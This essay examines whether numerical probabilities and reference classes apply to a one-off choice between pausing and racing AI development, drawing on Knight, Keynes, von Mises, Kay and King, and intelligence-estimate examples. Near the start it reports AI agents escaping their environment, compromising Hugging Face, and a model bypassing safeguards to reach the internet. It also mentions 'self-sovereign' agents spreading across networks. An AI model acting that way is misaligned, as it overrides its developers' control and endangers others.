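# Whether probabilities and reference classes apply to one-off strategic decisions about AI

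## What does a probability mean for an event that happens only once?

A probability is a number from 0 to 1 that expresses how likely something is. Probabilities for dice, insurance and rain are based on obvious symmetries or long records. A one-off (or singular) event has no such record, because nobody can repeat it under similar conditions and count the outcomes. Philosophers, statisticians and economists have disagreed for about a century over whether numerical probabilities apply to such events, and the disagreement is now relevant to AI policy.

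Broadly, a government or an AI laboratory can either pause, meaning deliberately halt or slow development of the most capable AI systems, or race, meaning develop them as fast as possible to stay ahead of rivals. It will choose under conditions with no close precedent, and a bad enough result would leave no second attempt to learn from. Suppose an adviser tells a government that the chance of catastrophe is 4% if it pauses and 12% if it races. What do those numbers mean, and should the government act on them?

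### The choice in 2026

Laboratories have already made small versions of this choice. OpenAI paused parts of its work on frontier models (the most capable ones) after its agents escaped their intended environment in the summer of 2026 and compromised Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, according to Axios' *Labs are begging for someone to slow the AI race*. In September it paused training and evaluation of most of its capable models because an internal model had bypassed its safeguards and reached the internet without permission. On 30 November its rival Anthropic postponed the main training run of its next model by at least six weeks and promised to wait 14 days before using any new frontier model to improve later ones, according to Business Standard's *Is AI development outpacing human control?*

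Many people inside the industry want more than this. In July, 1,386 employees of frontier AI companies signed *Pacing the Frontier* (2026), a statement asking the US government to support an international effort to build the tools for slowing automated AI development. Anthropic's chief executive argued in *We Must Pace the Frontier* (Amodei 2026) that developers must improve their models more slowly so that the prevention of risks can keep up.

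President Trump rejected the proposal within days. Garekar (2026), in *Why Trump will not yield to an AI slowdown*, attributes his refusal to the view that the United States is competing with China for leadership in AI. Axios quoted Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent as saying, "We can't pause. You can't, because the Chinese won't pause." Hsiao (2026), in *Trump calls AI slowdown a conspiracy that helps China*, reported that Chinese state media called the proposal a containment strategy and that European governments said halting AI was not an option. But according to The Business Times' *'Beyond our control'*, Democratic victories in the midterm elections and growing public concern have made safety legislation in the United States more likely.

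### Why one overall figure does not settle the choice

The most quoted numbers in this debate are overall chances of catastrophe. Evan Hubinger, who leads alignment science at Anthropic (research on making AI systems behave as their makers intend), wrote in September that he personally put the chance that AI kills all humans within the next decade at more than 10%. But a government choosing between a pause and a race needs a separate probability of catastrophe for each option. These are conditional probabilities, the probability of one thing given another. For example, the chance that a die lands on 1 is 1/6, but it rises to 1/3 given that the die lands on an odd number.

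Write C for catastrophe, and suppose that a pause and a race are the only courses open. The overall figure is then a weighted average:

P(C) = P(C | pause) × P(pause) + P(C | race) × P(race)

A forecaster who thinks a pause and a race are equally likely could arrive at an overall risk of 10% from different beliefs, which would support different decisions. She may believe that the risk is 2% after a pause and 18% after a race, or that it is 10% either way, in which case a pause would not reduce the risk. Or she may believe that it is 18% after a pause and 2% after a race, because she expects a less careful rival to take the lead. If she is instead nearly certain that the race will go on, her overall figure is close to her figure for a race and carries almost no information about the risk after a pause.

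In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026), Amodei rejects the picture of AI as a throw of "grim cosmic dice" with a fixed probability of disaster, because the size of the risk depends on what developers and governments do. One can accept this without sharing his further belief that the right choices can make the risks very small.

A probability of catastrophe "given a pause" means little until the speaker has said who pauses, for how long, and what rivals do, because "pause" covers very different acts. Amodei calls "stopping or pausing" infeasible and undesirable, yet he supports slowing down, which is a pause in the wider sense. In *Reacting to Dario’s “We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2”*, Lifland (2026), a forecaster at the AI Futures Project, uses his group's model to estimate that Anthropic's six-week delay puts off dangerous capabilities by a median of only two to three days, because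 research continues in the meantime. He thinks that making the risk very small requires many years of slowdown and probably an agreement with China.

Catastrophe can be more probable given the news of a pause even if the pause itself reduces the danger. OpenAI's September pause followed a security failure, so an outsider who heard of it learned that something had gone wrong and might reasonably have become more worried. A government deciding whether to impose a pause needs to know how likely catastrophe would be if it did.

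Even a good pair of conditional probabilities doesn't measure how bad each outcome would be. In *Despite the risks, this is the best chance to jump*, the pseudonymous wolajacy (2026) writes that never developing superintelligence would be worse than a moderate risk to humanity's existence, and that a pause now would probably end the investment boom that progress depends on. A reader who agreed could accept the adviser's estimates of 4% and 12% and still choose to race.

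### Five readings of probability

The arithmetic above works whatever the numbers refer to. Its rules require that no probability is negative, that a certainty has probability 1, and that the probability of either of two mutually exclusive outcomes is the sum of their probabilities. Suitably scaled lengths and areas obey the same rules, as the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Interpretations of Probability* (2002) points out, but nobody considers them probabilities. The rules also don't supply the starting values, except for certainties and impossibilities. Supplying the others requires an interpretation of probability, and five are in common use.

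The oldest interpretation counts **equally possible cases**. A fair die lands on an even number with probability 3/6, because three of its six faces are even. This works for a single throw, so the interpretation allows a probability for a one-off event, provided that someone can say which cases are equally possible. Outside games of chance, that condition is hard to meet. Suppose a factory makes cubes with sides of up to one foot. The probability that a cube's side is less than half a foot is 1/2 if we treat all side lengths as equally possible, 1/4 if we treat all face areas that way, and 1/8 if we treat all volumes that way, although the cubes are the same. An AI race has no natural set of equally possible cases either. Counting catastrophe and no catastrophe as the two cases would give each a probability of 1/2, but splitting either case would change the answer.

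If probability is a **logical relation to evidence**, the number measures how strongly a body of evidence supports a claim. For example, given the seismological data, California will probably have a major earthquake this decade. That claim concerns one place and one decade, so a single case can have a probability on this reading. The difficulty is finding the correct measure of support. The philosopher Rudolf Carnap studied miniature worlds, such as one with three objects and one property. His preferred rule gives equal weight to four possibilities: none, one, two or all three of the objects have the property. If one object turns out to have it, the probability that a particular second object has it rises from 1/2 to 2/3. But if one instead gives equal weight to each of the eight ways of distributing the property over the objects, the probability stays at 1/2, so observing one object provides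 no evidence about the others. Logic alone does not determine which rule is correct. Frank Ramsey, an early critic of the logical reading, said that he could not discern such relations.

Physicists say that a radium atom has a probability of roughly 0.0004 of decaying within a year. If we interpret probability as a **physical tendency**, this number describes the atom and its situation, whatever anyone believes, and even a single atom has such a tendency. (Some versions of this view define the tendency by what would happen in a long run of trials, and these fit the single case less easily.) Physicists can measure the rate because radium atoms are alike and there are a great many of them. It is much less clear what would have a 12% tendency towards catastrophe, or how anyone would measure it, since there is only one world and one race.

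A **credence** is a person's degree of belief in a claim, expressed as a number from 0 to 1. Someone who thinks it will probably rain in Canberra this week has a credence above 1/2 that it will. A person can have a credence about any claim she understands, including one about a one-off event, because credences don't require repetition. However, two people can look at the same race, hold credences of 1% and 50% in the same outcome, and both obey the rules of probability.

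**Frequency** is the only one of the five views that rules out the single case. It defines a probability as the share of cases in a long series that turn out a certain way. The mathematician Richard von Mises gave this view its strictest form. In *On the Foundations of Probability and Statistics*, he wrote that the sole aim of the theory is to describe mass phenomena and repetitive events, such as games of chance or attributes that occur in a large population.

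Von Mises's best-known example is the death rate among men who had taken out insurance before the age of forty, after a full medical examination and at the normal premium. Of these men, 1.1% died in their forty-first year. For von Mises, that figure describes only the group. He wrote that the phrase "probability of death" has "no meaning at all for us" when applied to one member, Mr X, even if we know his health and way of life in detail. In his view, Mr X has no individual probability of death, known or unknown. Mr X also belongs to other groups with different death rates. This is the reference class problem, and the philosopher Alan Hájek has argued that rival interpretations of probability face it too.

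On von Mises's view, the adviser's 12% is neither too high nor too low, because there is no series of AI races in which to count catastrophes. To defend the figure, she must mean something else by it. Most likely she is stating a credence, and she may also be claiming that the evidence supports it.

### Known probabilities, listed outcomes and outcomes nobody can list

People also differ in how much they know about what might happen, and the terms for this come mostly from economics. The legal scholar Sunstein (2024), in *Knightian uncertainty in the regulatory context*, sorts the situations that a regulator may face. *Risk*, in the economist Frank Knight's sense, is uncertainty that people can measure because they know or can calculate the probabilities, as when an activity kills one in 100,000 participants. Under *Knightian uncertainty*, people can list the possible outcomes but cannot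 assign them probabilities. Under what Sunstein calls *ignorance*, they do not even know what kinds of harm they face. *Radical uncertainty*, a broader term from the economists John Kay and Mervyn King, means uncertainty that neither calculation nor data can resolve, often because nobody can list the outcomes.

The border between risk and Knightian uncertainty is gradual. Sunstein observes that a regulator who knows only that a probability lies between 1.99% and 2% is practically in a situation of risk, whereas one who can say only that it lies between 1% and 99% hardly knows anything. Probabilities may be missing, he says, because the event is novel or impossible to repeat, because it depends on parts of a system that interact in unforeseeable ways, or because the factors that decide it are too many to identify in advance. A race to build advanced AI plausibly has all of these features.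 Research can turn ignorance into uncertainty and uncertainty into risk, which is one argument for waiting, though waiting also has drawbacks.

The choice between a pause and a race seems to involve Knightian uncertainty about the outcomes people have identified and some ignorance of outcomes they haven't. Some outcomes are widely recognized, such as developers losing control of a system, a rival state taking the lead, or cures for diseases arriving later than they might have. People think of others over time. In September 2026, for example, Dean Ball, OpenAI's head of strategic futures, wrote of "self-sovereign" agents that would earn money, buy their own computing power and spread across networks. No one can show that the list of outcomes is now complete. Subjectivist Bayesians, however, hold that any event can have a credence, so they would deny that people ever have to do without probabilities.

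### Meaningful, well founded, useful

Disagreements about a stated probability often confuse three questions: whether the number means anything, whether it is well supported, and whether it helps anyone decide. The philosopher Wesley Salmon proposed three tests for interpretations of probability, quoted in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, that separate much the same questions. An interpretation must make the rules of probability true, provide a way to find the values, at least in principle, and give values suitable for guiding action.

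The answers can differ. The insurer's 0.011 is well founded and useful for setting premiums, but for von Mises it means nothing when applied to Mr X. Conversely, in an example of Jon Elster's that Sunstein repeats, a political scientist could state her credence that Norway will be a democracy in the year 3000. The number would make sense as a report of her belief, but Elster doubted that anyone would even contemplate acting on it.

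A poorly supported probability estimate may still be useful. Suppose a government would choose a pause if racing adds more than one percentage point to the chance of catastrophe. One adviser says it adds 5 points, another says 40, and neither can cite a record of similar cases. If the government is confident that the answer lies in that range, it can choose the pause without deciding which adviser is closer.

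Hubinger's figure of more than 10% is meaningful as a credence, and he offered it as a personal opinion. Its grounds are harder to judge. In the post that Axios quoted, he cited no frequency, and his reason was that Anthropic does "not yet have a plan to solve alignment for superintelligence". That is evidence of danger, but it does not show why the figure should be 10% rather than 3% or 30%. Even with good grounds, the figure would be of limited use in choosing between a pause and a race, because Hubinger did not say how much a pause would reduce the risk.

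## What did Knight and Keynes think could not be measured?

Hubinger's figure of more than 10% is a statement of belief, which leaves open what would make such a number a measurement. The economists Knight (1921), in *Risk, Uncertainty, and Profit*, and Keynes (1921), in *A Treatise on Probability*, answered this question independently. People who doubt that one-off events have numerical probabilities still appeal to both. Both men accepted that we can know something about such events and reasonably make judgments about them, but they denied, for different reasons, that these judgments are always measurements.

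### Knight's three kinds of probability judgment

Knight wanted to explain why businesses make profits. According to the economic theory of his day, competition pushes the price of a product down to the cost of making it, including labor, land and capital, so nothing should remain for the owner. Knight argued that profits exist because owners act on opinions about a future they cannot measure. He distinguished three ways of arriving at a probability to separate this kind of uncertainty from the kinds that leave no room for profit.

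An **a priori** probability is calculated from equally possible outcomes, such as the faces of a perfect die. Knight thought it would be ridiculous to throw such a die a few hundred thousand times to find the probability of a six. Calculation works here because the throws are alike in every respect that could favor one face over another.

A **statistical** probability comes from counting. Nobody can calculate from general principles how many buildings in a region will burn down next year, but an insurer can estimate the number from past records. Buildings differ far more than throws of a die do, so the insurer sorts them into classes that are as uniform as possible. Careless sorting gives misleading results. For example, American soldiers in the Philippines had a lower death rate than the general U.S. population, but this did not show that the Philippines were healthier, because the general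 population includes groups, such as the very old, that an army does not.

An **estimate** is all people have when there is no valid basis for sorting cases into classes. Knight's example is a manufacturer deciding whether to make a large investment in expanding his factory. He does what arithmetic he can, but in the end he relies on judgment. He cannot calculate the probability that his judgment is wrong, as he could calculate the odds for a die. He also cannot find it by counting how similar decisions turned out, because too few are similar enough to his own.

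Knight admitted that there is no sharp line between the last two kinds, because nothing is absolutely unique and anyone can form a class by accepting a loose enough similarity. The manufacturer could look up what share of past factory expansions succeeded, but Knight found it hard to imagine that anyone would act on that figure. So he meant by a "unique" decision one for which no available class is similar enough to be informative.

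### Insurance and profit

Sorting cases into classes matters because losses that can't be predicted individually can be predicted across a large enough group. A champagne producer cannot tell which bottles will burst, but the proportion that do is nearly constant. He counts the loss as a cost, like wages, and passes it on to his customers.

Insurance does the same for people who own only one house. Suppose that each of 10,000 houses has a 1% chance of burning down this year, and that the fires are independent. The insurer expects 100 fires, and the actual number typically differs from this by about 10 (the standard deviation, √(10,000 × 0.01 × 0.99), is 9.9). With a million houses, the insurer expects 10,000 fires and is typically off by about 100, so the error falls from 10% of the expected loss to 1%. Each owner is still no better able to predict whether their own house will burn down.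 Knight pointed out that fires are not fully independent in practice, because they spread from house to house.

Knight wrote that a measurable risk is "not in effect an uncertainty at all", because grouping cases can remove it. He also noted that underwriters at Lloyd's, the London insurance market, would insure businesses against a unique event, the postponement of a royal coronation, based on little more than guesswork. Competent underwriters who write many such policies still cover their losses, because their errors of judgment tend to cancel out. Uniqueness therefore only partly explains why a business decision can't be insured. The other reason is moral hazard, the tendency of people with insurance to take less care. A factory's success depends largely on the manufacturer's own judgment, which an insurer can neither describe objectively nor control.

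In Knight's account, the entrepreneur bears this uncertainty. She promises her workers and lenders fixed payments in advance and keeps whatever is left when she sells the product. If everyone knew the probabilities, competition would turn the expected losses into ordinary costs, and the average profit would be zero. Since people have only opinions, the entrepreneur makes a profit when events turn out better than the market expected and a loss when they turn out worse.

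### Did Knight accept subjective probabilities?

Knight insisted that people form estimates of unique events and act on them. A businessman judges how an investment will turn out and how far to trust that judgment, then acts on both. He may express his confidence as a fraction, such as eight chances in ten. Knight objected to treating that fraction as an objective probability that the judgment is correct, which he called "meaningless and fatally misleading".

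Knight also conceded that when only a single case is at issue, "there is no difference for conduct between a measurable risk and an ...". He added that intelligent people rarely treat a decision as a single case, since they will face others of similar importance, but he made an exception for decisions that put a person's whole fortune or life at stake. A choice between an AI pause and a race that could end in catastrophe looks like such an exception. If it is, then by Knight's reasoning a government equally confident in two estimates of 12% would act on them in the same way, even if one came from long records and the other from an adviser's judgment.

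Passages like this have led to a dispute about what Knight meant. By the 1960s the economist Milton Friedman had rejected the distinction between risk and uncertainty, arguing that we may treat people as if they assigned a probability to every conceivable event. In *Knight on Risk and Uncertainty* (1987), the economists LeRoy and Singell argued that Knight himself took it for granted that people act on subjective probabilities (credences, in the terms used here), and that by "uncertainty" he meant situations in which insurance markets fail.

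LeRoy and Singell argued that anyone who denies subjective probabilities must also deny that people can choose consistently among lotteries. Kay (2020), in *Radical Uncertainty*, accuses them of rewriting history. He replies that Knight and Keynes did deny that people can choose this way, and that rational people decline to bet on most things.

Much in Knight's text supports LeRoy and Singell. Knight proposed "subjective probability" as another name for uncertainty, and he blamed moral hazard as well as uniqueness for the limits of insurance. He also wrote that most decisions probably rest on opinions that turn out, on examination, to be opinions about a probability. But he stopped well short of saying that people always act as if they had subjective probabilities. He wrote that most people never examine their opinions this way, and he described ordinary decision-making as a good deal of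 irrelevant mental rambling that ends with one's mind made up.

His arithmetic also differs from the modern theory. He wrote that a man's overall confidence is the probability he estimates multiplied by his degree of trust in that estimate. A man who gives a venture a 4/5 chance of success, and trusts that estimate to degree 3/4, would then be 3/5 confident of success. The modern calculation would also include the chance that the venture succeeds even if his estimate is wrong.

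Kay is right that Knight thought nobody could measure the probability of a unique business outcome. But people could still have credences about it, and Knight plainly thought they have something like credences. He seems to have accepted that people hold degrees of confidence in unique events while denying that these measure anything in the events themselves.

Townsend and colleagues (2024) offer a third reading, which does not rely on probabilities. They take true uncertainty to be about what is possible, and statistical uncertainty to be about what is actual. Knight did mention events so revolutionary that failing to expect them is hardly an error of judgment, and this resembles what Sunstein calls ignorance. But he gave such events only a sentence, and his main argument is about outcomes that a manufacturer can name.

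### Keynes on probabilities without numbers

Keynes understood probability as a logical relation between evidence and a conclusion. He thought that calling a conclusion "probable" without specifying the evidence was like calling a town "three miles away" without saying from where. He wrote the relation as a/h = α, which means that the evidence h justifies a belief of degree α in the conclusion a. What the evidence justifies does not depend on what anyone thinks. Two advisers who disagree about the danger of an AI race may both be right if they have different evidence, but if they have the same evidence, at least one of them has misjudged what it supports.

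Keynes argued that the degree α need not be a number, because things can have an order without having measurable distances between them. He was replying to the many mathematicians who had assumed that if one probability can be greater than another, it can in principle be two or three times as great. One face can resemble a portrait more closely than another face does, but it rarely makes sense to say that the resemblance is twice as great. A generalization is more trustworthy after three successful experiments than after two, but nobody has found a principle that determines how much more.

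Lloyd's underwriters would quote a price for almost any risk, but this does not show that they could measure it. An underwriter needs only a premium that is higher than the risk, so the price does not have to express a precise belief. Before the American presidential election of 1912, Lloyd's quoted 60% to pay a total loss if Woodrow Wilson won, 30% for William Taft and 20% for Theodore Roosevelt. These cannot all be probabilities, because they add up to 110% and only one candidate could win. A broker who sold £100 of cover on each man would collect £110 and pay out at most £100, so he was sure of a profit of at least £10 without having to decide how likely any of them was to win.

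Keynes also discussed a court case about a newspaper beauty contest. Entrants sent in some 6,000 photographs, and readers' votes reduced the field to 50 women, from whom a Mr. Hicks was to choose 12 winners. One of the 50 did not get a fair chance to attend the final selection, and she sued for the value of her lost opportunity. An appeal judge reasoned that her average chance had been about one in four, since 12/50 is 24%. But she had come first in her district, which put her ahead of finalists who had not, and the outcome depended on Mr. Hicks's taste. No one could say how much either fact should change the figure. Keynes thought the court could arrive at a number only by ignoring part of the evidence.

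Keynes thought that some pairs of probabilities cannot even be ranked. He imagined three sets of experiments, each supporting a different generalization. The first set contains the most experiments, the second varies the irrelevant conditions most carefully, and the third supports the generalization with the widest scope. He thought the question of which generalization is most probable had no answer. Similarly, if the barometer is high but the clouds are black, rain may be neither more likely than not, nor less likely than not, nor as likely as not. One may then decide on a whim whether to take an umbrella.

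Keynes pictured probabilities on a map where several paths lead from impossibility to certainty. Numerical probabilities lie along one path, and the others lie on paths of their own, which may cross. One probability is greater than another only if you can travel from the lesser to the greater while always moving towards certainty. Two probabilities, X and Y, can therefore both be greater than a third, W, even though X is not greater than, less than or equal to Y. A probability without a number can also be lower than a numerical one, as when the evidence shows that an event is less likely than a coin landing heads but doesn't fix a figure for it. Later theories of probability ranges made this idea precise.

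Keynes held that new evidence produces a new probability rather than revealing the old one, so he rejected the idea that the number always exists and we just don't know it yet. On his view, a government that pays for research into the dangers of AI is acquiring better evidence, and the probability of catastrophe on that evidence may or may not be numerical.

Keynes argues mainly from examples in which we can see no way to find a number, which does not prove that no way exists. His argument also assumes that we can perceive what evidence supports. Frank Ramsey denied that he could perceive this, and he began his rival theory in *Truth and Probability* by criticizing Keynes.

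### The weight of evidence

A probability, numerical or not, doesn't show how much evidence it is based on. Keynes called the amount of evidence the *weight* of an argument. New evidence may raise or lower the probability of a conclusion, but it always increases the weight.

New evidence can also leave the probability unchanged. Suppose a box holds a huge number of black and white balls in an unknown proportion. You have no more reason to expect white than black, so the probability that the first ball you draw is white is 1/2. You then draw 100 balls, putting each one back, and get 50 white and 50 black. The evidence still favors neither color, so the probability that the next ball is white is still 1/2, but you now have much more evidence to base it on.

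The difference appears when one more ball arrives. If you treat every proportion of white balls as equally likely at the start, the probability that the next ball is white, after w white balls in n draws, is

(w + 1) / (n + 2)

| Evidence so far | Probability of white | After one more white ball |
|---|---|---|
| No draws | 1/2 | 2/3 |
| 50 white and 50 black | 51/102 = 1/2 | 52/103, or about 0.505 |

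Drawing a white ball raises the probability by 17 percentage points when there is no earlier evidence, but by only half a point after 100 draws. Keynes thought the formula absurd as a general rule for reasoning from experience, but the two values of 1/2 do not depend on it, since they follow from the symmetry of the evidence.

The adviser's 12% could likewise come from an afternoon's thought, or from years of research that found equally strong reasons for raising and lowering it. A government would have more reason to expect further study to change the first estimate than the second. But weight cannot always guide such decisions, because Keynes thought that the weights of two arguments, like probabilities, can be ranked only in some cases. For example, it is unclear whether a hundred safety tests on today's models carry more weight than a careful theoretical argument about future ones.

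### "We simply do not know"

Keynes gave the most famous statement of his position in *The General Theory of Employment* (1937), an article in the *Quarterly Journal of Economics* that restated his economic theory. Sunstein mistakenly dates the statement to 1921, the year of the *Treatise*. In the article, Keynes criticized economists for treating every risk as something an actuary could compute exactly. He thought this might work in a world where people soon consumed whatever they produced, but people accumulate wealth for results that may be decades away.

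Keynes distinguished degrees of uncertainty. In his sense of the word, roulette is not uncertain, life expectancy is only slightly uncertain, and the weather is only moderately uncertain. His examples of real uncertainty were the prospect of a European war, the price of copper and the rate of interest 20 years ahead, the obsolescence of a new invention, and the position of private owners of wealth in 1970. He wrote that there is no scientific basis for any calculable probability about these matters: "We simply do not know."

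That sentence need not mean complete ignorance, though it suggests that when read alone. Keynes wrote of *calculable* probability, and his earlier book allows for probabilities that nobody can calculate. In early 1937, someone could reasonably have thought a European war more likely than it had been before German troops entered the Rhineland the previous year, without being able to say how likely it was.

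People still have to act, and Keynes described three conventions that let them behave as though they had done the calculation:

- They assume that the present is a better guide to the future than past experience would justify, and they largely ignore changes whose nature they cannot foresee.
- They assume that current prices and output already reflect a correct view of the future, until something new turns up.
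- They distrust their own judgment and copy the majority, which is often copying others in turn.

Keynes was explaining this behavior, not recommending it. Because the conventions have such weak grounds, he expected the opinions based on them to change suddenly and violently. Sunstein's example of the first convention is that people may reason that AI will not cause terrible harm because earlier innovations did not. The third would apply to a government that joined the AI race because other governments had, if each of those had also joined because others had.

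### What each argument implies for one-off events

Knight thought a one-off event lacks an objective probability because nobody can group it with enough similar cases to count. Keynes thought the evidence may be too mixed or too slight to support a number. Sunstein quotes a similar contrast from Gerrard (2022), who argues that Keynes ultimately connected uncertainty with the weight of the evidence, whereas Knight defined it in terms of probability.

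Knight and Keynes can disagree about whether even an ordinary event has a measurable probability. The historian Edward Gibbon used mortality tables to calculate how long he could expect to live. By Knight's standard this is a statistical probability, because there were many men to count. Keynes thought that learning more about an individual could make such a precise figure unavailable. He supposed that a doctor then examined Gibbon and found his prospects better or worse than the tables indicate. Nobody could say by exactly how much, so the figure from the tables would no longer apply.

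Suppose researchers spend a year studying one advanced AI system. Knight would say this brings them no closer to an objective probability unless the results let them group the system with others whose outcomes they know. Keynes would say the year's work has added weight, and may have made catastrophe more or less probable, even if nobody can put a figure on the change.

Keynes's theory also suggests that a government could compare two options without numbers, most clearly when the evidence about them differs by a single relevant fact. If two races are alike except that developers in one must pass an additional effective safety test, catastrophe is less probable in that one. A pause differs from a race in several ways. It gives researchers more time to prevent accidents, but it may also let a less careful rival take the lead. These considerations may be like Keynes's high barometer and black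 clouds, in which case catastrophe would be neither more probable after a pause, nor less probable, nor equally probable. Someone who accepts the theory could still argue that one consideration clearly outweighs the other, but she would have to show that it does.

Knight noted that even if we can't group a decision with similar decisions, we can assess the person making the estimate by grouping their judgments across many different situations. Businesses do this informally when they choose managers, and he considered sound judgment the main thing that makes someone valuable in business. A government could assess its advisers in the same way. But Knight thought that such assessments remain largely intuitive, and that a person's ability in one field of prediction is only a limited guide to their ability in another.

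## What does Kay and King's "radical uncertainty" add to the objection?

Knight and Keynes wrote mostly about outcomes that people can name, such as a failed factory or a European war. John Kay and Mervyn King, a former governor of the Bank of England, revived this case in *Radical Uncertainty* (2020). They put much more weight on outcomes that nobody has thought of, and they proposed a way to make decisions without probabilities. King's College London's *Beyond positivism* welcomed the book as a timely challenge to experts who rely on mathematical models, but *Review of the book John Kay and Mervyn King, Radical Uncertainty*, written for researchers who study uncertainty, found Kay and King sometimes confused about probability.

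### Stable processes and long records

Like Knight, Kay accepts numerical probabilities when people can calculate them, as in a card game, or estimate them from past cases, as with motor accidents. He adds that the process must be stable, so that the pattern behind the known cases also holds for the next one. Kay thinks most situations in which people now use probability models don't meet these conditions, and that making up numbers for them helps nobody.

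Stability matters because even a long record can mislead if the process changes. *The frame problem in quantitative practice* (Fauriat, 2026; the author discloses that a language model wrote the prose) retells the old example of a turkey whose farmer feeds it every morning. Each meal makes the turkey more confident of the next, so it is most confident just before the farmer kills it for the holiday. A record of a hundred AI models released without catastrophe would have the same weakness if the next model differed in a way that matters, such as being able to improve itself.

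Kay uses the coronavirus pandemic as an example. He and King had written that we must expect an epidemic caused by a virus that does not yet exist. But Kay holds that it "makes no sense to ask" how probable an outbreak in Wuhan in December 2019 was. In a summary for New York University, he and King make the more cautious claim that people "did not know enough to attach a probability" to it.

The cautious version is Keynes's point about slight evidence. The bolder version, that the question makes no sense, is hard to defend because it implies that some comparisons we can be certain of make no sense either. For example, an outbreak in Wuhan that month cannot have been more probable than an outbreak somewhere in China that year, since the first would be an instance of the second.

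One could even have produced a figure. If, for illustration, a new virus causes a pandemic once in 25 years, or 300 months, and Wuhan has 1% of the world's risk, then the chance that a pandemic starts there in a given month is 1/300 × 1/100, or 1 in 30,000. This number has a meaning, even though Kay and King could fairly ask what anyone would do with it. A health ministry deciding how many masks to store, for example, needs the chance of a pandemic starting anywhere.

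Their book also describes the forecaster Nate Silver's calculation of the probability of the September 11 attacks as meaningless. The blogger datascienceconfidential replies in *Reading 'Radical Uncertainty'* that anyone who calculates a probability does so within a model, and that the result makes sense given the model, however bad the model is. On this view, Kay and King should have attacked Silver's model.

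### The capital of Pennsylvania

Kay complains that people use "likelihood", "confidence" and "probability" interchangeably. Someone who knows that capitals tend to be principal cities may think it *likely* that Philadelphia is the capital of Pennsylvania. Someone who has looked it up is *confident* that the capital is Harrisburg. But Kay considers it meaningless to give Philadelphia a *probability* of 0.7, because it either is the capital or isn't.

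A card lying face down is also already either an ace or not, yet card players give it a 4/52 probability of being an ace, and Kay accepts probabilities in card games. So a probability can't be meaningless merely because the matter is settled. Bayesians say that in both cases the probability measures the speaker's ignorance, which is why it changes to 1 or 0 when she turns over the card or opens an atlas.

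Kay could answer that a shuffled deck justifies the 4/52 and that nothing comparable justifies the 0.7. That objection is better, but it concerns the grounds for the number, not its meaning. Stating a number also makes the grounds easier to check. The largest city is the capital in only about a third of US states. A foreigner who knew this, and whose only other knowledge of Pennsylvania was that Philadelphia is its largest city, should put the probability that Philadelphia is the capital nearer 1/3 than 0.7. She might never have noticed the mistake if she had only said "likely".

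Kay is more convincing when he warns against acting on such a number. The sensible thing is to look up the answer. Anyone who offers a bet on it probably knows it already, which is one of his reasons for thinking that rational people decline most bets.

### The odds on bin Laden

Whether Osama bin Laden was living in a compound in Abbottabad, Pakistan, was also a settled fact in spring 2011, but President Obama could not look it up. Kay writes in *The Point Of Probabilities* that after the intelligence failures over Iraq, the US government had told analysts to express their confidence as probabilities. The leader of the CIA team put the chance at 95%. Most advisers said about 80%, and some said 40% or even 30%. Obama answered, "This is 50-50. Look guys, this is a flip of the coin." He later complained of "probabilities that disguised uncertainty".

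*Handling and Mishandling Estimative Probability* (Friedman and Zeckhauser, 2014) argues that there was a logical way to combine these estimates. If one of two identical-looking urns holds 40% red marbles and the other holds 80%, someone who picks an urn at random has a ½ × 40% + ½ × 80% = 60% chance of drawing a red marble. Likewise, a president who finds estimates of 40% and 80% equally plausible should act on 60%. If he finds the higher one twice as credible, he should act on 67%. The four estimates of 40%, 60%, 80% and 95% average 69%, well above 50-50. Friedman and Zeckhauser would also give the lowest estimate less weight, because it came from a "Red Team" whose job was to doubt the evidence.

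Kay and King think Obama meant that he had to decide without knowing whether bin Laden was there, not that the probability was 0.5, and his later complaint supports this reading. But what Obama meant doesn't settle what his advisers' estimates implied. If raiding the wrong house would have been as bad as finding bin Laden would have been good, the raid was worth ordering only if the chance was above 50%, so the difference between 50% and 69% mattered. Cassam (2021), reviewing the book in *John Kay and Mervyn King*, recommends comparing their discussion with Obama's memoir, and refers readers to David Omand's *How Spies Think* for a more sympathetic view of Bayesian reasoning in intelligence work.

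Kay also objects to working with a set of estimates like this: "Different guesstimates of the same thing do not constitute a probability distribution." He is thinking of Monte Carlo simulations, in which a computer runs a model thousands of times with randomly varied inputs. He accepts that they can illustrate the range of possible outcomes or identify the inputs that matter most. But he is right that repetition creates no evidence. A forecaster who runs a model of an AI race 10,000 times learns what her assumptions imply, but nothing new about AI races.

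Friedman and Zeckhauser avoid this mistake because they treat the four estimates as opinions to be combined, not as observations of bin Laden. They also warn that averaging works only if the advisers have the same evidence. In their example, two analysts both initially put the chance that a country will attack its neighbor at 5%. One learns that the country is secretly importing arms and moves to 30%. The other learns of unannounced air force exercises and moves to 40%. Someone who knew both facts should be more worried than either analyst. If the imports and the exercises are independent signs of an attack, the rules of probability give about 84%. A government could make the error they warn about if it averaged its advisers' figures for an AI race without asking what each adviser knew.

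Friedman and Zeckhauser largely agree with Kay about the difference between likelihood and confidence. They want analysts to report confidence as *responsiveness*, meaning how far an estimate might move as new information comes in. This puts Keynes's idea of weight to practical use. For example, analysts might put the chance that bin Laden is in the compound at 70% and add that, within a month, there is a 15% chance that they will rule it out, a 35% chance that they will confirm it and a 50% chance that they will learn nothing. The expected future estimate must still be 70%, because analysts who expected to raise their estimate should raise it now. But a president who heard this would have more reason to wait than one whose analysts had run out of sources.

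The chapter *Subjective Probability and International Politics* argues that calling subjective probabilities meaningless has consequences that no foreign policy analyst could accept. If a president learns nothing from "80%", it is unclear why he should learn anything from "probably". Kay avoids this problem by keeping "likely" and rejecting only the number, but he then needs Keynes's argument that likelihoods can be ranked even when they have no numerical measure.

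### "What is going on here?"

Kay and King want decision-makers to first ask "What is going on here?" and look for the best explanation of what they observe. At Abbottabad, for example, the resident might have been bin Laden, another terrorist, a drug dealer or some other wealthy recluse. Decision-makers then form a *reference narrative*, a realistic account of how events are meant to unfold, such as a business strategy or a policy. Kay and King call anything that might derail this narrative a risk, and a good plan survives such events, including ones nobody predicted. Kay borrows two features of such plans from engineering. Modularity allows one part to fail without bringing down the rest, and redundancy provides more capacity than seems necessary. He thinks banks forgot both before the 2008 financial crisis, when they returned "surplus" capital to their shareholders. Such a plan will probably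 not be the best possible, but Kay thinks people can only aim for one that is good enough.

A government's reference narrative for an AI race might be that the country's developers keep improving their models, safety research keeps up and China stays slightly behind. An adviser who tells this story has to explain how things could go wrong, which she could skip if she only reported a 12% chance of catastrophe. The explanation also gives the government something to act on.

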